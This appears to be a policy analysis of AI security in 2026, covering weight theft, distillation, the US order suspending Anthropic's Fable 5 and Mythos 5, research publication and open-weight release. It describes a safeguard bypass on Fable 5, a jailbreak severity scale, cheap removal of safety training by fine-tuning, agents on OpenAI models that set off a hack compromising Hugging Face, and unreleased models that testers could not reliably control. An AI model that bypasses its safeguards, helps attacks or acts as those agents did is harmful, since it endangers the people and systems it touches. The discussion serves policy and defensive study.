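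The speaker in *Security*, a talk from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that laboratories do not publish their security levels. Indirect evidence suggests that none had reached level 5 by mid-2026. The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets out requirements for that level, appeared only in May. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society and concluded that the field still lacked systematic security practices. The experts ranked a national strategy for deterring states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems as the top priority. They also wanted hardware that protects weights while a model is running, and public money for defences that no company can justify commercially. Several of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services and could profit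 from some of these recommendations, although RAND had independent reviewers check for bias.

A model's weights are far larger than its text answers, which helps defenders. If a data centre limited its external connection to one megabyte a second, copying Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights would take 18 days, giving staff time to notice.

Research methods have no such protection. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies a similar five-level scheme to the know-how that improves models, which an employee can pass on in a short conversation. Protecting it means restricting what researchers may discuss and with whom, which slows their work and affects foreign staff most.

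Export controls restrict where a model's owner may send its weights, whereas weight security protects them from theft. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 contained the first US export control written for weights. According to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with an exception for companies from allied countries. It applied only to what the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called closed-weight models, so anyone could still publish weights without a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS never enforced the control and formally removed it on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that restricted chip rentals.

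### Limiting what rivals learn from the answers

A rival can distil a model without access to its weights by training its own model on the original's answers to a large number of questions. The rival still needs chips and a reasonably good model to start from, but it avoids much of the work of discovering how to produce good answers.

A limit on each account's use is a weak defence. Suppose a rival wants 10 million answers, and the provider investigates any account that sends more than 1,000 questions a day. One account would need 27 years to collect the answers without exceeding the limit, but 500 accounts would need only 20 days, so the provider has to work out which accounts belong together by checking identities, payments and patterns of questions. These checks take some privacy from honest customers. They can also flag academics who send thousands of questions to test a model, particularly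 those in countries the provider already distrusts.

American accusations of distillation became more official during 2026. Anthropic has often warned that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories extract its models' abilities by systematically questioning them, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*. In September, the three US security agencies accused Chinese developers in general of distillation. Several of those developers dispute that their progress depends on it.

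Both sides could be partly right, because a laboratory can distil a rival's model and still owe most of its progress to its own research. The best evidence is in the American companies' records, which can show that linked accounts asked millions of questions. But the records cannot show how much the answers improved the Chinese models, and the companies would gain from restrictions on Chinese competitors. Similar phrasing in two models' answers is weak evidence of copying, since both may have trained on AI-written text from the public web. An independent auditor with access to the records could settle whether large-scale copying took place, but could only estimate its effect on capability.

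### The order of 12 June 2026

The US government's most drastic attempt to control who uses a hosted model lasted 18 days. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a few trusted partners for defensive work.

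Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented a customer in a suit against the government. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) describes the measure as the first export control to target specific AI models.

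Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to do this to be sure of complying with the directive, and later explained that it could not reliably check nationality in real time. Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*, adds that selective blocking was impractical on a service that many customers share.

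Checking passports at login would not have solved the problem, because many people use a model through other companies' software. If an American bank built Fable 5 into a program for its staff, an employee in Toronto and an Indian engineer in New York could both use it, but Anthropic would see only requests from the bank. The bank would have to check every user and block some of them. National Law Review advised companies to look for such hidden connections, including automated agents that pass requests to the model without anyone choosing it.

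The order also threatened to separate Anthropic from some of its staff. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* names three prominent employees who were born abroad, including co-founder Chris Olah, but their citizenship was not known.

### Whether using a model counts as an export

If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, American law treats the release as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. This is called a deemed export. An engineer in California who explains a controlled manufacturing process to a visiting Chinese colleague may therefore need the same licence as one who emails the instructions to Beijing. The rule does not count American citizens or permanent residents as foreign nationals.

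The idea fits a laboratory's own engineers fairly well, because someone who works directly with the weights has the technology itself. Harvard Law Review's essay therefore treats their access as probably a release. A customer, by contrast, sends a question and gets an answer without seeing the weights or the code. In 2016 BIS said that merely having potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing about the technology. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds that BIS issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 saying that remote use of software was not an export. Those opinions were still on the BIS website when Lutnick sent the letter.

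The Commerce Department could respond that access to a model is equivalent to release, since a determined user can rebuild some of its abilities from its answers, a process called distillation. According to the Harvard Law Review, a close parallel in ordinary software weakens that argument. Programmers can, with great effort, work backwards from a finished program to something like its source code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs.

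The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested instead that an individual answer might be controlled technology if it contains information needed to make a controlled item. This argument would avoid the question of release, because every user receives the answers. But Commerce restricted the two models themselves and did not identify any answers or controlled items.

The letter had other legal weaknesses. It relied partly on a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but it also applied to Canadians and Britons. It also relied on a power to set interim controls on emerging technology. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Representative Sam Liccardo's office, two Democrats and two Republicans asked whether Commerce had consulted and given public notice, as the law granting that power requires.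 S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told Congress that other departments had not reviewed Commerce's letter and that the law did not require such a review for that type of letter.

The government's position looks strong for staff who handle weights but weak for ordinary customers. No court has settled the matter. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case after access returned, as its lawyers report in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The November chip rule does not settle it either, because it concerns computing power and does not cover access to models. However, it lets BIS send more individual notices of this kind to chip suppliers.

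### The evidence about Fable 5

Kessler said that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, made such assessments. The general worry was reasonable, because Mythos-class models were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and only safeguards kept those abilities out of the public version. If users could remove the safeguards, foreign intelligence services could have used the full model by buying a subscription.

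Anthropic disputed this, saying the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix the flaws. The model found some known, minor flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and China's Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models the company tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic argued that a general standard of recalling models over such narrow bypasses would stop nearly all new releases.

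Anthropic stood to gain from this conclusion, but others can repeat its comparison. If the results hold, the order took a useful tool away from defenders while foreign attackers could get the same help from a Chinese model. The House members were right to ask Commerce whether the worrying ability was unique to Fable 5 and whether officials had tested other models against the same standard.

Officials can fairly reply that they did not have these results on 12 June. A bypass within days of a launch might have been the first sign of something worse, such as a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. That risk would justify a short pause while CAISI checked the report, but it does not explain why the order was based on nationality or why Anthropic initially received only verbal evidence.

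Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, have since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks. It has four criteria:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools
- Breadth: how many kinds of attack it helps with
- Ease of weaponisation: how little work it takes to turn the result into an attack
- Discoverability: how easily others can find the technique

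By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on capability gain and breadth. It might score higher on ease of weaponisation, because it needed only a simple request. The draft will need a rule for combining these scores. Adding them could make a harmless but easy technique look serious. Multiplying them, as Ding and Dafoe do for strategic assets, would keep its total low.

### How access returned

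On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts their number at around 100. The permission covered foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day.

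In between, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens both requests and answers. It blocked the technique in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time and passed blocked requests to an older model, Opus 4.8. It also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Anthropic said that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. The company also promised the government earlier access to future models, faster warnings about jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research.

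The order had kept out foreigners, but the remedy was a filter that applied to every user, and none of these changes concerned nationality. Nationality seems to have mattered mainly because export law let Commerce act quickly, and no other law gave it the power to order a recall.

### Defenders first, or tests before release

Governments and companies have gentler ways to control access, such as giving defenders a new model first. Under Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, Anthropic gave a small group of partners a preview version of Mythos so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. In the earlier example of two sides searching for software flaws, giving the defender the better model first cut the chance of a successful attack from 94 to 5 per cent.

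The weakness of this approach is that someone has to choose which defenders get access first. A small hospital or a foreign water company may run the same vulnerable software as a large American bank and still have to wait. When Mythos 5 came back, American organisations got it first, while Anthropic was still working with the government on access for international partners.

OpenAI similarly limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 in June, this time because the White House asked it to. It released the model first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that OpenAI objected to such a process becoming the long-term default.

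President Trump's executive order of 2 June offers a third approach. It directs agencies to set up a voluntary system in which developers can give the government a model up to 30 days before release. Officials can test the model and agree with the developer on which trusted partners should get it early. By 5 August the White House had not published the detailed framework, but Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that it would focus on the cyber risks of the leading American models and exempt open-weight ones. The exemption is awkward because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model if a later test finds a problem.

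| | Export-control letter | Defenders first | Voluntary testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | About 90 minutes to comply, then 18 days to restore full access | Protection starts with the first release | Up to 30 days before release |
| Legal basis | Export law, with disputed authority over remote use | The company's freedom to choose its customers | An executive order, with no duty to take part |
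| Openness to challenge | Companies and customers can sue, but a short order may end before a court rules | Those left out can only ask | A developer can refuse, but risks an export-control letter |
| Cost to allies and foreign researchers | Everyone abroad lost access, as did Americans | Many wait while chosen partners go first | A delay of weeks, and longer if officials choose mainly American partners |

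Testing an unreleased model and then giving defenders early access is the better routine. This reveals problems before customers depend on the model, and it delays foreign users' access by a few weeks at most if the early-access partners include organisations in allied countries. It works less well for dangers that appear only after release, for which a fast emergency power has some value.

The present emergency power is badly designed, though. *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) summarises Rozenshtein's argument that the government showed it could shut down a leading model without any settled standard for when it should. Anthropic itself supports a power to block unsafe releases if Congress sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. Such a law could make an emergency order lapse after a week unless officials produce written evidence,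 and could require them to test whether other models have the same ability. Mayer Brown suggests a smaller step. BIS could publish the technical thresholds that concern it under existing rules, so that developers would know in advance which models might need a licence.

Clear thresholds would also improve the voluntary system. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has tools to limit a model's distribution if they do not follow the path in the executive order. In deterrence terms, the threat is credible but poorly communicated, because developers know what the government can do but not what would trigger it. A cautious company might delay harmless models or exclude foreign customers.

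### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Commerce's order came during a separate dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense. The department wanted fuller access to Claude, but Anthropic refused terms that would have allowed mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The department responded by labelling the company a supply-chain risk, which limits the use of its products by military agencies and defence contractors. In early June, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth rejected Anthropic's petition to change the label, and a court case was unresolved as of 11 June (Fortune, 2026).

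The two measures are hard to reconcile as security policy. Commerce treated Anthropic's models as too valuable for foreigners to use, while the Pentagon considered Anthropic too risky a supplier for its own contractors. Meanwhile, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had about six Anthropic engineers on site to help it use Mythos, according to a Financial Times report that Small Wars Journal mentions. The measures are easier to understand as pressure on a company, because both show a developer that it can lose customers at short notice if it falls out with the government.

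Supporters of the Pentagon can argue that elected governments, not companies, should decide how armed forces use a lawful technology. A military that needs a supplier's permission may also find its plans blocked in a crisis. But the Pentagon could have dealt with that risk by buying from another developer. The label went further and penalised Anthropic for the limits it had set, by discouraging other businesses from working with it.

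The dispute also made the June order harder to trust. Rozenshtein cited open political hostility towards Anthropic as one reason to see the order as an abuse of power. There is no public proof that Commerce acted out of hostility, and its concern about cyberattacks was plausible. But Commerce gave its reasons privately and consulted no other department, so outsiders had little evidence to rule that motive out. This matters to foreign governments because a hospital or ministry abroad that relies on an American model can lose access in an evening because of a political dispute in Washington.

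## How to decide whether to publish AI research

A laboratory can guard its models closely and still help its rivals by publishing how it built them. But withholding research also has drawbacks, and many of them affect outsiders who never find out what was withheld.

### What openness gives and what it may cost

Publication lets other researchers repeat an experiment and find its mistakes. Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers* cites Theranos, a blood-testing company that reached a value of $9 billion without a peer-reviewed paper to support its technology and turned out to be a fraud. Publication also speeds up work elsewhere. More than 2 million researchers in 190 countries have used AlphaFold 2, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Defenders can prepare for an attack only if they know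 it is possible, and the public can hardly judge a company's safety claims without evidence.

But publishing a paper may also help someone do harm, or help a rival company or state catch up. Laboratories have a commercial reason to cite the first danger when they are more worried about the second. The two can also overlap. A method for training models with a tenth of the compute hurts nobody directly, but it would let a Chinese laboratory do ten times as much training with the chips it has.

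### The Corson report and NSDD-189

In the early 1980s American officials feared that the Soviet Union was gaining militarily from open American science, and some wanted to restrict unclassified university research. A National Academies panel led by Dale Corson, a nuclear physicist and former president of Cornell University, studied the problem in *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), usually called the Corson report. The panel found that much American technology had reached the Soviet Union but that universities had contributed little of it. It preferred "security by accomplishment" to security through secrecy (Federation of American Scientists, 2012).

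The panel would have restricted unclassified university research only if all four of these conditions held: the technology was moving quickly from basic science to use; it had direct military applications or, if it was dual-use, involved production techniques; the Soviet Union stood to gain a significant military benefit from it soon; and no country with looser controls could have the same knowledge.

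In September 1985, President Reagan set US policy on research controls by issuing National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985). It defines "fundamental research" as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, as distinct from proprietary research and industrial development. Federally funded fundamental research stays unrestricted as far as possible, and if national security requires control, the government must classify it. Agencies must consider classification before they award a grant, so researchers know the terms before they start and can decline the money.

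*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, soon pointed to a loophole in the directive and its covering memorandum. The directive also left existing statutes, including export law, in force. But the Defense Department later reaffirmed the policy, as reported in AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*.

NSDD-189 gives little guidance to the leading AI laboratories, because they are private companies doing proprietary research. It is more relevant to universities, because American export rules exempt fundamental research only if the researchers have not accepted restrictions on publishing it. A university that lets a sponsor veto its papers may therefore need deemed-export licences for its foreign students.

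### Encryption code and the Bernstein case

American export rules once treated encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle at Berkeley in 1990 and wanted to post it on the internet. The State Department told him two years later that he needed an export licence, which he could not get, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*. Under the same rules, the department allowed the export of a textbook, *Applied Cryptography*, with code printed in it but required a licence to export the same code on a floppy disk.

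Bernstein sued. A district court held in 1996 that source code was speech under the First Amendment and that the rules were a prior restraint, meaning censorship before publication. In May 1999 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed. Judge Fletcher reasoned that people write source code for other people to read, though in a specialised language. She wrote that a government that licenses speech may hold it back only for a short, fixed period and must promptly prove the need in court.

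*Bernstein* is a weak precedent for the claim that code is speech, though people often cite it as proof. The court stressed that not all software is expression (Global Freedom of Expression, *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, 1999). The judges then agreed to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules before they could. Bernstein challenged the new rules too and lost in 2003 for lack of standing, so no higher court gave a final answer (Brausch, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, 2016).

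A US government order blocking publication of an AI paper or readable training code would probably face a serious First Amendment challenge. The First Amendment argument is weaker for model weights, because nobody can read them. Controls can also outlive their purpose. By the late 1990s strong encryption was available outside the United States, so the US export licence rules burdened American authors while doing little to keep encryption from anyone else.

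### The H5N1 influenza papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported altering H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. In one experiment the virus reached ferrets in adjoining cages 75 per cent of the time, though it became less lethal as it spread more easily. Critics feared that the research could lead to an accident or give terrorists a recipe. According to NTI's *Between publishing and perishing*, Fouchier and Kawaoka replied that ignorance of the threat was itself dangerous.

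The US government's biosecurity advisory board at first recommended unanimously that the journals publish only redacted versions and that responsible scientists receive the details separately. No system existed for deciding who qualified or for sending them the details. In February 2012, a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication once the teams had addressed safety and communication concerns. According to the National Academies, the board reconsidered in late March with more information about risks and benefits, and voted, though not unanimously, to publish both revised papers in full. CIDRAP's *DURC policy in flux in the wake of published H5N1 studies* (2012) describes the eight months of controversy before the second paper appeared in June.

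The board reviewed the work late, when the viruses already existed and it was widely known that the experiment could succeed, which is itself useful information. There had been earlier chances to review it. In 2006 a panel convened by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) called for experiments on how bird flu might start to spread between people, and the NIH then funded Fouchier's project, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. In 2007 the board listed seven types of "dual-use research of concern", at least two of which fit the flu experiments, according to NTI, but no binding rule required funders to check proposals against the list.

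The government issued such a rule on 29 March 2012. The researchers had also agreed to pause their experiments that year, according to The Intercept (2022). In 2014 the government paused funding for some of this research, and in 2017 it began to require a special review before paying for it. AI laboratories can also review experiments before they begin. They should ask whether a dangerous result should become public when a team proposes the experiment, because the team can then change the design or drop it.

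### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) apply the offence-defence balance to individual pieces of knowledge. They ask whether publishing one would do more to help attackers cause harm or to help defenders prevent it.

Shevlane and Dafoe consider whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway and whether they could use it. Publication matters most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply a finding but could not have made it themselves. For defenders, Shevlane and Dafoe also consider how many people would work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and what it would take to spread it.

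An invented example shows how these factors combine. Suppose 100 groups would misuse a finding. Ten could discover it alone, another 30 could use it if they read about it, and 60 could not use it at all. Publication raises the number of capable attackers from 10 to 40. If A is the number without publication, B the number with it, and each does the same harm, publication reduces total harm only if it lets defenders stop a share of attacks greater than

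1 − A/B

Suppose 10 groups could discover a finding alone and use it in one attack each, while publication would raise the number of groups to 40. Publication then reduces successful attacks only if the defences it makes possible stop more than 75 per cent of them. A software repair that stops 95 per cent leaves two successful attacks, so publication helps. A public warning that stops 30 per cent leaves 28, so publication does harm. But if 35 groups could already have discovered the finding alone, the same warning would cut successful attacks from 35 to 28.

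Computer security researchers have long favoured disclosure, usually after a delay for repairs. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that this makes sense for software but depends on conditions that other fields often lack:

| Knowledge | Is there a good defence? | How easily does it spread? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | Usually, within weeks | Easily, through automatic updates |
| How to derive a building's master key from an ordinary one | Only replacing the master-key system | Slowly, building by building |
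| How to make a dangerous virus | Sometimes; HIV still has no vaccine | Depends on the treatment |
| How to enrich uranium for a bomb | Hardly any | A centrifuge design does not help anyone build a better bunker |

Many misuses of AI are likely to exploit social habits, which are hard to change. Criminals have already used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive over the telephone. This worked because people recognise one another by voice, and a software update can't change that habit. Automatic detection helps less than it seems to. The developers of Grover, a model for writing fake news, found that articles that got past its detector were harder to catch afterwards, unless the detector was retrained on many of them.

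Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would worsen security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. They did not weigh the wider benefits of open science, so their conclusion is not enough on its own to decide whether to publish.

Much of the worry about AI has since shifted to cyberattacks, where the flaws are again in software and can be repaired. This restores only part of the case for disclosure. A researcher who reports a flaw lets the software's maker fix it, but a paper on training models to find flaws lets both attackers and defenders look for new ones indefinitely.

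### Questions to ask before publishing

Shevlane and Dafoe's factors and the three earlier disputes suggest an order for the decision:

1. Does a law, grant or contract already restrict the work?
2. What could readers do with the paper that they cannot do now, and how much skill and compute would they need?
3. Would the people who might misuse it get the knowledge anyway? Shevlane and Dafoe exclude the excuse that another team will soon publish, and recommend asking what rule the whole field should follow.
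4. What could defenders do with it, and how soon would protection reach the people at risk?
5. Can the authors leave out the dangerous parts, or give them to defenders first?
6. What would outsiders lose if the paper stayed secret?
7. Who besides the authors will decide, and when will they look at the decision again?

Most papers need go no further than the second question, because they give nobody a new way to do serious harm.

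The safety example is a 2026 report by the non-profits METR and Redwood Research. It came after autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models set off a hack that compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The capability example is the 2017 paper in which Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind the GPT models.

| Question | Hugging Face report | Transformer paper |
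|---|---|---|
| Existing restrictions | OpenAI's confidential information | Google's own approval |
| New abilities for readers | Few, unless it describes unrepaired flaws | A better way to process language, with no direct route to harm |
| Available anyway? | No; OpenAI holds the full records | Probably within a few years |
| Use to defenders | Other developers can look for the same behaviour in their own agents | Little that is specific |
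| Parts to hold back | Flaws, until someone repairs them | None on security grounds |
| Loss from secrecy | The public would depend on OpenAI's account | Much of the later progress in AI |
| Decision | Publish and mark what is missing | Publish |

In the Hugging Face case, the last question was the hardest. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that the investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, and that they got a more complete set of transcripts only on their last visit, after they pointed out gaps. OpenAI redacted nonpublic information, and the investigators changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to its comments. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they admitted that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in after an accident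 had influenced how they drafted and redacted the report.

Publishing the transformer paper in 2017 was an easy decision on security grounds but a harder one commercially. A current DeepMind researcher could not imagine the company releasing that paper now, according to Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. The security decision would also be harder for a comparable advance today, because better general methods now produce models that can attack networks. A laboratory might reasonably publish the result but withhold the training details for a few months while defenders use the stronger model. To justify a longer delay, it would need evidence that rivals were not about to find the method themselves.

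### What laboratories withhold

Google DeepMind used to publish more freely. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on certain papers and required researchers to get several approvals (*Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*, 2025). The newspaper spoke to seven current and former DeepMind scientists (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). Their account suggests that the motive was competition rather than concern about misuse.

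DeepMind also limits what departing staff can take to competitors. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes paid leave of up to a year during which some senior researchers cannot take another job.

Researchers have measured how much AI companies disclose better than they have measured how disclosure affects science. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores companies on what they make public about their main models. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to its 2023 level of 37, according to Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026). The 2025 edition added new companies and criteria that are harder to compare, so the fall probably overstates the change in disclosure. IBM scored 95 and xAI scored 14. DeepSeek and Meta scored low even though they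 had published model weights, so an open-weight model can still come with little information about its training.

John Ioannidis and colleagues at Stanford counted papers from 317 AI start-ups worth more than $1 billion. Herald Business reports that 166 of them had never led a published paper. In 2025 the group led 950 of the world's 919,486 AI papers, or about 0.1 per cent. The study leaves out Google and Meta, which are not start-ups, and a low count could mean either that a company hides its discoveries or that it has none. The study does show that investors aren't rewarding publication, since a company's value had almost no correlation with its number of papers (0.017).

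Neither study shows that secrecy has slowed science. The head of the Norwegian start-up Iris.ai predicted in The Next Web that DeepMind's rules would slow science. That is plausible, but AI has advanced quickly since. Researchers could measure the effect by comparing how fast other groups build on findings that companies published at once with how fast they build on similar findings that companies held for six months.

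### Limits on foreign researchers

In March 2026 NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, announced that it could not accept papers from institutions under US sanctions. Its foundation is in California and must follow American law. According to UDN, the conference had usually handled such cases one by one in earlier years, after accepting a paper. Reuters' *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers from US-sanctioned entities* (2026) names Huawei, a past sponsor of the conference, and the chip maker SMIC among the excluded institutions.

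The China Computer Federation told researchers to stop submitting papers to NeurIPS and reviewing for it. The China Association for Science and Technology stopped funding travel to the conference and said it would no longer count NeurIPS papers in its funding programmes. According to *Top AI conference NeurIPS issues apology for following US sanctions policy* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, NeurIPS apologised the same day, blamed a misunderstanding with its lawyers and clarified the policy. NeurIPS still accepts papers only from "compliant" institutions and individuals.

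Rejecting these papers would have protected little, because a conference submission gives the author's knowledge to the reviewers. American researchers would have lost an early look at Huawei's work. The sanctions left NeurIPS little choice about sanctioned institutions, but a government that wants to protect its own discoveries should look first at what its laboratories send out.

Such rules also affect people they do not name. UDN quotes a doctoral student in the United States who ran into informal barriers when looking for a job there, after having interned at a Chinese institution that was later sanctioned. Reuters reports that Washington has investigated a growing number of Chinese scientists at American universities. If talented researchers leave as a result, the United States loses some of the accomplishment that Corson's panel wanted to rely on.

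### When secrecy hides safety problems

Withholding research can keep dangerous methods from attackers, but it can also hide evidence that a product is dangerous. According to Sherwood News, former DeepMind researchers said the company held back work that showed its own models performing worse, as well as work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. Such delays protect a company's reputation but may leave customers relying on a model with known faults.

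The problem is greatest for models that only a company's staff can use, because outsiders have to learn about them from insiders. In November 2026 Axios, citing more than two dozen people, reported that unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic were far more capable than the public ones and that researchers had no reliable way to control them during testing (summarised in Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*).

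Insiders may be afraid to speak. Some of DeepMind's British staff found a clause in their contracts that barred them from criticising Google for life. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that Google has dropped the lifetime ban for new hires and told staff it would not enforce it against people who leave, but has not changed existing contracts. British law voids such a clause where it would stop a worker from reporting certain dangers or crimes, but staff who are unsure of their rights may still keep quiet.

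Outside evaluators can see more, but they depend on the companies for access. Reuters reports that as late as 5 October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators working inside the companies could publish, although both had publicly endorsed editorial independence. Anthropic says this is not true of all its discussions. It says that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI says it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over whole reports.

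Companies have reason to protect their methods, which an evaluator could take to a competitor. But information about how a model works may be both a trade secret and the best evidence of its risk. OpenAI lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions, which is a start. Evaluators could also state whether each redaction protects security or commercial interests and whether it affects their conclusions. A government testing body such as CAISI or AISI could read the unredacted report. A company could then keep a method secret without hiding the danger its researchers found.

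## How to decide whether to release model weights

Anyone who downloads a model's weights has a working system, whereas readers of a research paper still have to build one from its ideas. A developer cannot take weights back after publishing them, so it has to judge how people will use a model before seeing most of the uses.

### Why release is permanent

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face in early November 2026. It could delete the files, but everyone who had downloaded them could still use and share their copies. It could also publish a safer version, but attackers could keep using the old one. The Decoder reports that AISI warns the growing cyber skills of open models create a "persistent and irreversible" risk of misuse.

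Most safeguards stop working once a model's weights are published. The developer's filters run on its own servers, so they don't apply to a downloaded or stolen copy. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests does change the weights, but it mostly suppresses dangerous abilities rather than removing them. A user can reverse it by fine-tuning, which means briefly training the model further on examples of dangerous requests followed by helpful answers.

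Researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat for $200. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) put the cost of removing safeguards from Z.ai's GLM-5.3, a much newer model, at a few thousand dollars of compute. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, attempted attacks in government tests with its safeguards still in place, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

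### The marginal-risk test

Marginal risk is the harm that a release would enable beyond what people could do without it. That baseline includes what attackers can already do with closed models through ordinary accounts, with existing tools such as hacking software, and with open models that others have published.

Suppose criminals would succeed in 100 attacks a year with what they already have, and in 130 if a developer published a new model's weights. The marginal risk is 30 attacks a year. If defenders could use the same weights to stop 10 of the 130, the net increase is 20. If another laboratory is certain to publish an equally capable model in three months, the developer's decision accounts for only a quarter of a year's increase, or 5 attacks. Laboratories can easily abuse that last step by claiming that someone else will publish anyway, an excuse that Shevlane and Dafoe rule out for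 research papers.

OpenAI faced an early version of the problem in February 2019 with GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of plausible English. The company feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam, so it first published only the smallest of four versions. It released larger ones in May and August and the full model in November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had published their own copy of the full model, trained with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. The staged release gave outsiders nine months to study the smaller versions, but nobody can say whether it prevented any harm, and it could only work while GPT-2 was hard to copy.

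In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, published *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. The report based its advice on marginal risk, comparing the risks and benefits of open weights with those of closed models and other existing technology. The agency found too little evidence to justify restrictions at that time, and advised the government to keep gathering evidence and be ready to act if the risks grew. That advice was sensible when open models could do little hacking on their own, but the same comparison can now lead to a different conclusion.

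Before releasing weights, a developer should name a particular harm and the people who might cause it. It should then measure what the model can do without its safeguards, because attackers can remove them. If release would add a serious risk, the developer can offer only hosted access, publish a smaller version, or delay releasing the weights while defenders use the hosted model.

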